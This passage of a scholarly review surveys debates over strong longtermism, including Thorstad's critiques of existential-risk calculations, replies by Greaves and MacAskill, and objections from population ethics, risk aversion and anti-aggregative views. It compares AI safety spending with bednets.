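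Thorstad leaves aside the possibility that advanced AI could end the dangerous period, for example by putting one capable agent in charge of managing the risks. This is a significant gap, since Greaves and MacAskill's case depends most on the example of AI. He also softened his verdict on the hypothesis, from "probably false" in the abstract of an earlier version of the paper, *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (Thorstad 2022), to not well supported in the later version.

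### Three alleged errors in the calculations

In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) applies similar reasoning to published estimates. He argues that they rest on a confusion between cumulative risk and risk per century, and that they leave out background risk and population dynamics.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that 10¹⁶ people could still live on Earth over the next billion years, so lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth 100 million lives. Thorstad points out that this has to be a reduction in cumulative risk, the chance of a catastrophe at any point in those ten million centuries. For humanity to have even a one in 100 million chance of lasting that long, the average risk per century must be below about two in a million. A reduction that sounds tiny may therefore require cutting the risk per century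 by a factor of 100,000. Thorstad accepts that Bostrom's claim is not strictly false, but thinks it is misleading.

Background risk is the risk from everything a project does not address. Thorstad's example is a 2017 study by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, in which spending $250 billion lowers the risk of a biological catastrophe by 1%. Their highest estimate of that risk is 2% a century. They assume that 10¹⁶ years of human life are at stake, so the spending saves 2 × 10¹² life-years, at about $0.125 each.

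If the total risk from all causes is 20% a century, humanity can expect far fewer future years. Thorstad calculates that the cost then rises to $50 per life-year, even if the spending lowers biological risk in every future century. If it lowers the risk only in this century, the total falls from 20% to 19.98%. That gives a 0.0002 chance of saving an expected five centuries, which works out to a billion life-years at $250 each. His benchmark for the best global health charities is about $100 per life-year, so a project that had looked 800 times better than the benchmark now costs 2.5 times as much per life-year.

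The result is sensitive to the background risk. If the total risk is only 1% a century, and half of it is biological, the same spending costs $50 per life-year, which is again better than the benchmark.

Thorstad applies the same correction to Greaves and MacAskill's restricted estimate of 10¹⁴ future people, which falls to 4 × 10¹⁰ at a constant risk of 20% a century. On their other assumptions, $100 spent on AI safety would then save 0.04 lives instead of 100. The same amount spent on bednets saves 0.025, so AI safety would still save 1.6 times as many lives, but strong longtermism requires far-future benefits to be many times greater. At a constant risk of 1%, AI safety would save about one life per $100, 40 times as many as bednets.

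Population dynamics concern how many people there will be if humanity survives. Longtermists often assume about ten billion people per century, but birth rates are falling almost everywhere. Thorstad cites a projection by Mike Geruso and Dean Spears in which women have an average of 1.66 children in the long run. At that rate, only 20 to 30 billion more people would ever be born, even with no extinction risk.

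Space settlement might also be slower than Tarsney assumed. If settlers spend a thousand years developing each planet before moving five light years to the next, they spread at 0.5% of the speed of light instead of 10%. Tarsney's grant then beats public health only if the yearly risk is below 0.0000145, rather than 0.000135.

### How much credence in lasting safety is enough?

The main reply is that we should not be certain that risk will stay constant. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, by the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025), argues that we should give some credence to reaching a state where extinction risk is close to zero, and that even a low probability of this gives preventing extinction an extremely large expected value. Tarsney treats uncertainty about the rate of later catastrophes in a similar way, with the most favourable possibilities dominating the average.

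This credence does not have to be tiny. A 1% chance that humanity lasts a billion years on Earth is enough to produce Greaves and MacAskill's 2019 figure of 10¹⁵ expected lives. On their 2021 assumptions about AI safety, $100 would then save 1000 lives. Even a 1 in 40,000 chance of lasting that long would make spending on AI safety a hundred times better than spending on bednets.

A billion safe years is a demanding assumption, because the average risk would have to fall to around one in ten million per century, a thousandth of Ord's estimate of natural risk alone. A less demanding assumption is a 1% chance that humanity soon eliminates the risks it creates and then faces only natural ones, at one in ten thousand per century. That still gives 10¹² expected lives, enough for AI safety to beat bednets by a factor of 40. Pandemic preparedness, on Greaves and MacAskill's figures, would still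 do much worse than bednets.

Thorstad's criticisms do not justify a credence below 1% in a short time of perils. He shows that the arguments for one are incomplete, but someone can consider a hypothesis "probably false" and still give it a 10% chance. To defeat the reply, he would need positive reasons to think lasting safety extremely unlikely. The same applies to population decline, since even a small chance that birth rates recover for good greatly raises the expected number of people.

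The reply makes the case depend on a future that may be unlikely, which strengthens the worry about fanaticism. With a 1% credence in a safe future and a 1 in 100,000 chance that $1 billion prevents an AI catastrophe, the combined probability is 1 in 10 million.

Space settlement offers a route to safety, but it helps least if existential risk is high. If settlements around other stars would make humanity safe after a hundred centuries, a civilisation facing a 20% risk per century has about a 1 in 5 billion chance of surviving that long. At 1% per century, the chance is 37%. Someone who shares Ord's view of the present danger therefore needs a faster route, while someone who thinks the risk is already low can reasonably hope that humanity will survive long enough to settle other stars.

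### Which decisions longtermism covers

In *The scope of longtermism*, Thorstad makes a separate objection that does not depend on existential risk being high. He gives three reasons for thinking that few decisions have a best option whose expected long-term benefits exceed the short-term effects of any alternative.

The first, which he calls rapid diminution, is that very large long-term effects are usually very improbable. If an action's long-term effects follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of ten lives, the chance of saving more than fifty is less than one in a million. As evidence, he cites economists' research on how long the effects of historical events last. Hiroshima and Nagasaki regained their pre-war populations by the mid-1950s, and decades after the bombing of Vietnam, economists found no significant differences in poverty or consumption between heavily bombed areas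 and others. Some effects may have lasted, such as the damage the slave trade did to trust in parts of Africa, but Thorstad notes that findings of lasting effects are few and disputed.

His second reason is washing out. He means that an action's possible good and bad effects largely cancel, not that its effects fade with time. When we know little about an action's long-term effects, he thinks we should start by treating benefit and harm as about equally likely. He thinks noisy forecasts should then change our view only slightly. In one model he describes, if forecasting errors have 99 times the variance of our initial uncertainty, we should keep only 1% of a predicted benefit. This can greatly shrink an estimate, but it does not by itself turn a benefit into a harm.

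His third reason is option unawareness. Perhaps treating seventeen particular children for blindness, each on a particular day, would greatly improve the course of history. Nobody could identify that option, so a donor cannot rationally be expected to choose it. The fewer options we are aware of, the less likely one of them is to have enormous long-term benefits.

Thorstad allows that asteroid detection may be an exception, because extinction is permanent, astronomers can predict orbits far ahead, and the US Congress already knew of a workable project when it funded the Spaceguard Survey in the 1990s. Using his lowest estimate of 10¹³ future people, he puts the survey's cost at about $7 per life. That figure omits the chance of an impact, which he gives as one in 6,000 per century. Including it raises the cost to about $42,000 per life, so asteroid detection is also more cost-effective than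 bednets only if the future population is larger.

Most of Thorstad's argument does not affect the narrower thesis of 2021, because he deliberately targets the broader 2019 version. Greaves and MacAskill now limit their claim to the most important decisions. In those decisions, a society or donor can choose among all causes, so the claim needs only one outstanding option, no matter how many others have negligible long-term effects. They also point out that if no current project is good enough, society could pay for research to find one, or save the money until one appears.

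Thorstad's remaining challenge is to Greaves and MacAskill's examples. He argues that engineered pandemics and AI are much harder to forecast than asteroids, and that attempts to reduce these risks can backfire. Effective altruists, who try to use evidence to do the most good, put at least $30 million into OpenAI hoping to make the industry safer, and may instead have helped a company that builds dangerous systems. This doubt also affects the narrow thesis, since only AI safety beats bednets on their restricted estimate.

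Greaves and Tarsney distinguish the narrow view from broader ones along three dimensions.

| | Minimal longtermism | Expansive longtermism |
|---|---|---|
| What to do | Reduce a few existential risks from technology | Many different things |
| Who should consider the far future | Mainly philanthropists, some policymakers and people choosing careers | Nearly everyone, in nearly every decision |
| How much to spend | Perhaps less than 2% of world income | Possibly more than half |

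They think the standard argument supports only the minimal view. Apart from reducing technological risks, the projects they find most promising are investing money for future altruists and encouraging space settlement.

The best argument they consider for extending longtermism to everyday choices is that almost everything we do slightly affects something important, such as economic growth. A good breakfast might make you more productive at work, and if the future is large enough, even this tiny effect could matter more than how the breakfast tastes. The argument depends on astronomical stakes. If reducing existential risk is only ten or a hundred times better than the best near-term alternative, such small effects may not matter. Thorstad's models therefore damage expansive longtermism more than the minimal kind.

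The best amount to spend on risk reduction depends on the same ratio. Greaves and Tarsney assume that each doubling of spending does the same amount of good. If an extra dollar for risk reduction now does 10 times as much good as a dollar given to the world's poorest people, the best amount is below 1% of world income. If it does 10,000 times as much, the best amount is about 71%.

### Outcomes nobody has thought of

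We can also be unaware of possible outcomes. Greaves and MacAskill imagine longtermists in the Middle Ages, who would probably have overlooked the value of science and might have tried to spread Christianity by force, and we may be missing something equally important.

They reply that a rational decision can rely only on what we know at the time. Better options may exist, but this does not count against the ones we have found, because their argument needs only a lower bound on how much good we can do for the far future. This is a good answer to unawareness of options. For unawareness of outcomes, they propose adding a catch-all state to the calculation for every possibility we have not considered. They believe their figures are reasonable even after allowing for it.

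The difficulty is that the catch-all state needs a value as well as a probability. Joe Roussos raised this problem in 2021, and Anthony DiGiovanni and others developed it in 2025. Suppose a project looks 100 units better than the alternative across the possibilities we have considered, and we give the catch-all state a probability of one half. The project is better overall only if it is less than 100 units worse in that state, and nothing we know seems to settle whether it is.

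Setting the difference to zero would mean assuming that unknown benefits and harms cancel exactly. Critics reply that we have reasons on both sides and no principled way to weigh them. For example, new technologies have often caused unforeseen harms, but we may also be biased towards noticing the dangers of acting. We could try to learn from similar decisions, but nobody has observed the effects of any decision over millions of years.

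Greaves and MacAskill's catch-all state therefore describes the problem without solving it, and they need a further argument to justify confidence in their figures. But the objection does not favour bednets, since saving a life today also has unknown effects on the far future. If we cannot value those effects, we cannot say which option does more good overall. Bednets are the better option only if we have some reason to set unforeseen effects aside.

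## Population ethics, risk aversion and duty, up to the 2025 volume

The estimates of lives saved in the debate with Thorstad count every future person who is never born as a life lost. Many philosophers reject that way of counting. On a person-affecting view, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone. Extinction would be terrible for the people it killed, but it would not be worse for the trillions who might have come later, because they would never exist.

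On such a view, preventing extinction is worth roughly as much as it benefits people who will exist anyway. If an AI catastrophe would kill all eight billion people now alive, $100 would save 0.008 of those lives on the 2021 assumptions about AI safety, about a third as many as $100 spent on bednets would save.

### Improving a future that exists either way

Greaves and MacAskill accept that the far-future case for preventing extinction may depend on controversial views about population. They reply that a permanent AI takeover or dictatorship could ruin the future even if people survive. Preventing such an outcome would improve people's lives in a future with a large population either way. The reply also works for those who expect the future to be bad on balance, since they can still prefer a less bad one.

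AI policy, like almost anything we do, changes which people exist centuries from now. Suppose that without AI safety work, 1,000 people will exist with a well-being of 20 each, and that with it, 1,000 different people will exist with a well-being of 60 each.

On a narrow person-affecting view, neither future is better because nobody exists in both, so the reply fails. A wide view pairs each person in one future with someone in the other and compares their well-being. In every pair, the person in the safer future is better off by 40, so that future is better.

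Greaves and MacAskill consider narrow views implausible because these views cannot rank such futures. Chappell (2024), in *QB*, objects on similar grounds and favours a position between the narrow view and total utilitarianism. Such a compromise need not weaken longtermism much. Even if we gave each future life only 1% of the weight of a present one, AI safety would still do 40 times as much good as bednets, assuming the restricted estimate of 10¹⁴ future people.

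The two populations are also unlikely to be exactly the same size. Katie Steele's chapter *Longtermism and Neutrality about More Lives*, in the 2025 volume, concerns the intuition that adding people to the world is neither good nor bad in itself. One way to model this intuition is to treat every life within some range of well-being, say 0 to 50, as neutral to add. We then choose a number in that range, subtract it from each person's well-being, and add up the results. We call one future better than another only if its total is higher whichever number we choose.

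Small differences in population don't matter much on this model. A future of 1,100 people at 60 beats one of 1,000 people at 20 by at least 41,000 units, whichever number from 0 to 50 we subtract from each person's welfare. But a future of 5,000 people at 25 beats the same 1,000-person future by 105,000 units if we subtract 0 and loses to it by 95,000 if we subtract 50, so neither is better. The reply therefore works only if AI safety changes the quality of lives a great deal compared with their number.

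The kind of catastrophe AI might cause also matters. If machines that were not conscious replaced humanity, the result would resemble extinction, and nobody would be left to have a worse life. The restricted estimate leaves out digital minds, so a reader who accepts both that estimate and a wide person-affecting view can count only disasters that leave many humans alive, such as permanent tyranny. If tyranny made up a tenth of the risk and removed half the value of each future life, $100 spent on AI safety would still do as much good as saving 5 lives, or 200 times as much as $100 spent on bednets. The case for asteroid and pandemic work fails on this view, since the reply covers neither.

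### When only bad lives count

Many people hold that we have strong reason not to create a miserable person but no duty to create a happy one. Philosophers call this the asymmetry. Applied simply, it makes extinction look desirable, because a long future is certain to contain some lives of terrible suffering, and its happy lives would not count in its favour.

Whether an asymmetric view leads to that conclusion depends on details such as whether one person's happiness can make up for another's misery. In *The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term* (2019), Teruji Thomas develops several complete versions of the view that also handle uncertain outcomes, and considers what they imply about extinction.

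In *Staking Our Future*, Mogensen suggests a version that avoids welcoming extinction. It distinguishes reasons that justify an act from reasons that require one. Saving a stranger at great risk to yourself can justify breaking a lunch appointment, although nobody could require you to take the risk. Mogensen proposes that misery can require us to act, while the happiness of a possible person can only justify acting. On this view, that happiness can justify continuing the human race despite the suffering of some, but it cannot require us to do so.

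Under this proposal, AI safety work to prevent a future of lives not worth living could be a duty, while work to replace a good future with a much better one would be admirable but optional.

### Does risk aversion favour survival?

Greaves and MacAskill have so far measured options by expected value, which gives no extra weight to bad outcomes. They think adding risk aversion would strengthen their case, since the projects they discuss reduce the risk of catastrophe. That is plausible if extinction is the worst possible outcome. But if a long and miserable future is also possible, extinction is only the middle outcome, and survival is the riskier option because it could lead to the worst one.

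Richard Pettigrew uses this point in *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction* (2022) to argue that a total utilitarian who is moderately averse to risk may have to prefer hastening extinction to delaying it. His argument uses risk-weighted expected utility, a theory Lara Buchak set out in *Risk and Rationality* (2013). One starts with the value of the worst outcome, then adds each successive improvement, multiplied by an adjusted probability of doing at least that well. A cautious person adjusts the probabilities downwards, for example by squaring them.

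Suppose survival has a 60% chance of leading to a future worth +100 and a 40% chance of one worth −100, and extinction is worth 0. The expected value of survival is 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 100 = +20. For the cautious person, the better future improves on the worse one by 200, and squaring 60% gives 36%, so survival scores

−100 + 0.36 × 200 = −28

Extinction, at 0, now looks better.

Buchak defends this kind of caution as rational. She also argues that when we choose for people whose attitudes to risk we don't know, we should assume the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable. This makes it harder to dismiss Pettigrew's argument as imposing one overly cautious person's preferences on everyone else.

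One natural reply is to question the numbers. If the good future is as good as the bad one is bad, even this cautious person prefers survival when the chance of the good future exceeds about 71%. If that chance is 60%, they prefer survival when the good future is at least 1.8 times as good as the bad one is bad. Someone who expects civilisation to correct its worst mistakes may find either condition easy to accept.

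Another reply is that nobody faces a choice between certain extinction and certain survival. Real projects change the probability of extinction only slightly, and this makes a surprising difference in the example.

| Chance of extinction | Expected value | Score for the cautious person |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20 | −28.0 |
| 10% | 18 | −29.9 |
| 20% | 16 | −30.7 |
| 30% | 14 | −30.5 |
| 50% | 10 | −27.0 |
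| 100% | 0 | 0 |

The cautious person would choose certain extinction over certain survival, yet would want to reduce a 10% risk of extinction to zero. A small reduction in the risk makes the score worse only when the risk is above about 23%.

This reply helps longtermists less than it seems to. Compared with a vast future, one in which humanity survives but stays small is worth almost nothing, so it belongs with extinction in the middle, between the vast good and vast bad futures. If both kinds of vast future are improbable, most of the probability lies in the middle, and Pettigrew's conclusion follows again. The reply also depends on Buchak's theory. Economists usually model risk aversion by giving extra well-being less weight the more there already is. If the good future then counts as +50 and the bad one as −100, survival averages −10, and any increase in the chance of survival makes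 the prospect worse.

Tarsney's argument from stochastic dominance suggests a different answer. Buchak's theory also respects stochastic dominance, so it too must favour the option with higher expected value when there is enough uncertainty about the rest of the universe. But that uncertainty would have to be large compared with the stakes in humanity's own future, and it may be that large only if there are many other civilisations.

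Pettigrew leaves open whether to accept his conclusion or to reject the total utilitarianism behind it. Someone who believes in rights can also say that hastening extinction would wrong the people it killed, whatever its effect on total welfare. Neither response restores the claim that risk aversion straightforwardly supports longtermism.

It does support one longtermist aim, improving the future if humanity survives. Raising the chance of the good future from 60% to 61%, and lowering the chance of the bad one by the same amount, improves the cautious score by 2.4 and the expected value by only 2. This makes it more attractive to work on preventing an AI tyranny or any other future worse than extinction.

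A donor can also be averse to the risk of making no difference, and this aversion favours bednets. If we square the 1 in 100,000 chance that $1 billion of AI safety spending averts a catastrophe, the benefit on the restricted estimate falls to 10,000 lives, compared with 250,000 from bednets. In *On the Desire to Make a Difference* (2024), Greaves, MacAskill, Mogensen and Thomas criticise this attitude for reasons similar to those in the earlier reply to ambiguity aversion. They add that donors who are each cautious about their own contribution can together produce a result that is worse by everyone's standards.

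### From what is best to what we ought to do

Greaves and MacAskill need a further argument to show that we ought to do what is best for the far future. Most moral theories allow for side-constraints, which are limits on what we may do to others even for a good cause, and for prerogatives, which permit us to favour our own interests. The stakes-sensitivity argument is meant to hold on any plausible theory of this kind. Its premises are:

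- If a great deal of value is at stake, no serious side-constraint applies and the relevant prerogatives are fairly minor, one ought to choose a near-best option.
- The most important decisions people face today meet these conditions.

It follows that one ought to choose a near-best option in those decisions. The axiological thesis implies that this option will be near-best for the far future.

The main premise is appealing because of how people judge emergencies. Hardly anyone agrees with Kant that lying is wrong even to save a friend's life, and in wartime people accept that they may have to give up luxuries or live apart from their families. The other premise is easiest to accept for a donor who has already decided how much to give, because switching charities costs nothing extra. On how much to give in total, Greaves and MacAskill say only that if morality sets a maximum sacrifice, rich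 societies are nowhere near it.

The 2019 paper relied on the broader principle that constraints and prerogatives tend to become insignificant when the stakes are high. The 2021 text allows for absolute prohibitions. It also denies that good long-run consequences could have justified the guillotine, because constraints against killing are so serious and there is nearly always another way to achieve as much good.

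### Better for whom?

Mogensen grants that far-future benefits can be overwhelmingly good but doubts that they create a duty. In one of his examples, Hiroko can conceive now and have a child who will be born blind, or wait a year and have a different child who will be sighted. He assumes that the sighted child would have a better life, so it would be better to wait. But if Hiroko doesn't wait, the blind child will have a life well worth living and could not complain about her choice.

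Hiroko may have the blind child if her only alternative is to have no child, and she may have no child if her only alternative is to have a sighted one. Mogensen admits that these two judgements don't prove she may choose the blind child over the sighted one, but he thinks anyone who denies that she may needs to explain why.

The obvious response is that far more is at stake in humanity's future than in Hiroko's choice. Mogensen answers by imagining that Hiroko faces the same choice again and again. If she may decline to wait once, she may presumably decline every time, even though the total value she forgoes can grow without limit. Large stakes alone would then not create the duty.

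Greaves and MacAskill reply with the example of climate change. Most of the expected damage will fall on people not yet born, and any serious climate policy will change who those people are, yet governments clearly ought to act. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the well-being of future people can never ground a duty if our choice affects their identities. It doesn't settle how strong the duty is when it competes with saving people alive now.

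### Many small claims

A huge number of small benefits can also add up to large stakes. In T. M. Scanlon's best-known example, Jones is trapped in a television transmitter room and receiving painful shocks, and rescuing him would interrupt a World Cup match. Many people think we should rescue him no matter how many viewers are watching.

Mogensen uses the case of Jones against the 2019 principle, but it is also a problem for the 2021 version. No constraint forbids leaving Jones where he is for a while, and with enough viewers the total enjoyment at stake becomes enormous. Relieving many people of slightly milder pain seems better than relieving one person of severe pain, and the same comparison can be repeated with milder and milder pains until it reaches annoyance. If "better than" is transitive, sparing enough viewers annoyance is better than rescuing Jones, which counts against anyone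 who insists that rescuing him is the better outcome.

Mogensen doesn't think this problem settles whether longtermism is true. If a certain benefit to one person always took priority over small chances of benefit to others, we would have to save one patient rather than vaccinate a population and save millions.

*Strong longtermism and the challenge from anti-aggregative moral views* (Heikkinen 2022) describes a donor who can give $1 million either to GiveDirectly, which would help about a thousand poor households, or to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI research group, for a tiny chance of helping an immense number of future people. On views that compare claims one person at a time, the households' claims are stronger.

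But Heikkinen concedes that such a view must also give some weight to totals, or it would sacrifice any number of unidentified lives for one identified life. The example therefore works only if the AI donation's advantage in expectation is not overwhelming. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, the advantage is at least several thousandfold. If Thorstad is right about background risk, it may be 40-fold or less, and Heikkinen's objection could then succeed.

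In *Longtermism and aggregation*, Curran (2025) makes the objection more precise. With the same money, a philanthropist can either save ten patients who will otherwise die or fund AI research for a country of 100 million people. The research lowers their shared risk of death from one in a million to one in two million, which saves 50 lives in expectation.

If claims are judged by each person's prospects, each patient has a claim to be saved from near-certain death, and each citizen has a claim to be spared a one in two million chance of death. Curran argues that so small a risk is not even relevant when set against the patients' claims. If a child is choking across the road, it would be wrong to refuse to help because crossing carries a tiny chance of being run over.

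The alternative is to consider the people who would actually die, whoever they turn out to be. If each citizen faced a separate risk, the philanthropist could tell the patients that about 50 other people would live because of the research. But an AI catastrophe would kill all 100 million or none, so the research would almost certainly save nobody. The philanthropist must therefore still reduce each citizen's claim to a two-millionth of its full strength.

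These examples compare AI safety with help for people facing certain or severe harm, whereas a bednet lowers one person's risk of death by around 1 in 800, at $4000 per life saved and about $5 per net. Society's $1 billion for AI safety would lower each future person's risk by 1 in 100,000, and it is far from clear that each future person's claim is irrelevant beside the claim of someone who needs a net. The gap is much wider for a donor with $10,000, because each net is just as effective but the gift would change the AI risk by only 1 in 10 billion.

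Greaves and MacAskill argue that discounting small benefits would rule out duties that people do have. A vote, a protest or a cut in one's carbon footprint gives any other person only a tiny expected benefit, and so did one soldier's decision to fight in the Second World War, but they hold that people are obliged to act in at least some of these cases. Heikkinen answers that small benefits can still create duties when nothing weightier competes with them. You may be obliged to vote, but not if voting means leaving someone to die.

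In a footnote, Greaves and MacAskill concede that none of their examples involves giving up a chance to save many identified lives, and that this may be a relevant difference. This matters because Curran describes exactly that choice. Greaves and MacAskill's examples defeat the view that small benefits never matter, but not the more moderate view that small benefits can't outweigh a life.

Curran raises a better example for them against her own position in *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*, her chapter in the 2025 volume. A volcano has a 0.05% chance of killing everyone in a city of ten million. A government can either protect the city or pay for one patient's treatment. Protecting the city saves 5,000 lives in expectation, yet on Curran's reasoning the government should treat the patient, which she admits is hard to accept.

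She answers that a government with many such schemes can be confident that some will save lives, but longtermist projects change the odds too little for any practical number of them to give that confidence. She is right if the risk of an AI catastrophe is 0.1%, Greaves and MacAskill's cautious figure, because even eliminating that risk would probably make no difference. But if the risk were 10% and society could halve it, AI safety work would have a 5% chance of averting disaster, a hundred times the chance in the volcano case.

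Floris (2026), in *Intergenerational moral inequality and the long-term future*, argues that distant future people already have moral status as "expected persons". That would help explain how we could owe them anything. It would not by itself answer Curran, who assumes for the sake of argument that their claims count like anyone else's and objects only that each claim is very weak.

### Room to choose whom to help

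Charlotte Unruh rejects the main premise of the stakes-sensitivity argument for a different reason. In *Against a Moral Duty to Make the Future Go Best*, also in the 2025 volume, Unruh argues that the duty to help others is inherently limited. We must help often enough, but we may choose whom to help and how, even when a better option would demand little more of us. On this view, someone who devotes years to a local school has done what the duty requires, however large the future may be.

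Chappell finds this latitude indefensible when helping requires no sacrifice. If you could save a drowning stranger by pressing a button your finger already rests on, it would be indecent to refuse because your personal cause is music. If a second button supported the arts and you could press only one, some people might let you choose the arts, but few would allow this if the first button prevented a genocide. Any latitude we have therefore shrinks as the stakes rise.

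This is a strong reply to Unruh, but it doesn't help against Curran. Each victim of a genocide has as strong a claim as anyone could have, so the example doesn't apply to stakes made up of tiny chances.

Chappell also thinks the argument over duty is too narrow, because a good person wants to know what is most worth doing, not just the minimum that morality demands. If "ought" refers to what is most worth doing, the deontic thesis can guide a conscientious donor even if nobody would be blameworthy for ignoring it. Heikkinen would object that choosing the greater total may be forbidden when claims like Jones's are involved, and that a forbidden choice can't be the more admirable one.

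### Caring less about distant people

Critics of the duty have mostly accepted that a person's distance in time makes no difference to how much we should care about them. Riedener challenges this assumption in *Authenticity, Meaning and Alienation*, though he agrees that time itself is irrelevant. He also agrees that family ties or gratitude cannot justify a large enough discount, because we ought to care a good deal about complete strangers, and a quadrillion of them would still outweigh almost everything else.

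Riedener's own reasons are authenticity and meaning. There is something hollow about praising a soup if you have lost your sense of taste. Riedener thinks we are in a similar position with people a million years from now, whose art, friendships and achievements we probably can't imagine. We can want their lives to go well in the abstract, but we can't appreciate what would make them good.

On meaning, he compares a sperm donor with the woman who raises the resulting child. Both helped to cause a happy life, but the mother's care and values shaped it, so it adds more meaning to her own life than to the donor's. Our influence on the distant future is even more accidental than the donor's influence on the child.

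The argument assumes that well-being consists at least partly of objective goods such as friendship and achievement, and that those goods will be very different in the far future. Riedener acknowledges that it would be weaker if only pleasure mattered. It is also weaker when applied to preventing harm, because we understand pain and oppression well enough to oppose them sincerely, whoever the victims are. Although he applies his view to the United States government, it is harder to see why a finance ministry should save fewer lives in expectation so that its spending is authentic.

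Riedener's conclusion is moderate. He objects to treating the near future as a mere tie-breaker in every decision, a position closer to the 2019 paper than to the 2021 one. He also thinks we should spend much more on the far future than we do now, and that the United States should invest more in AI safety while continuing to help Ukraine for the Ukrainians' sake.
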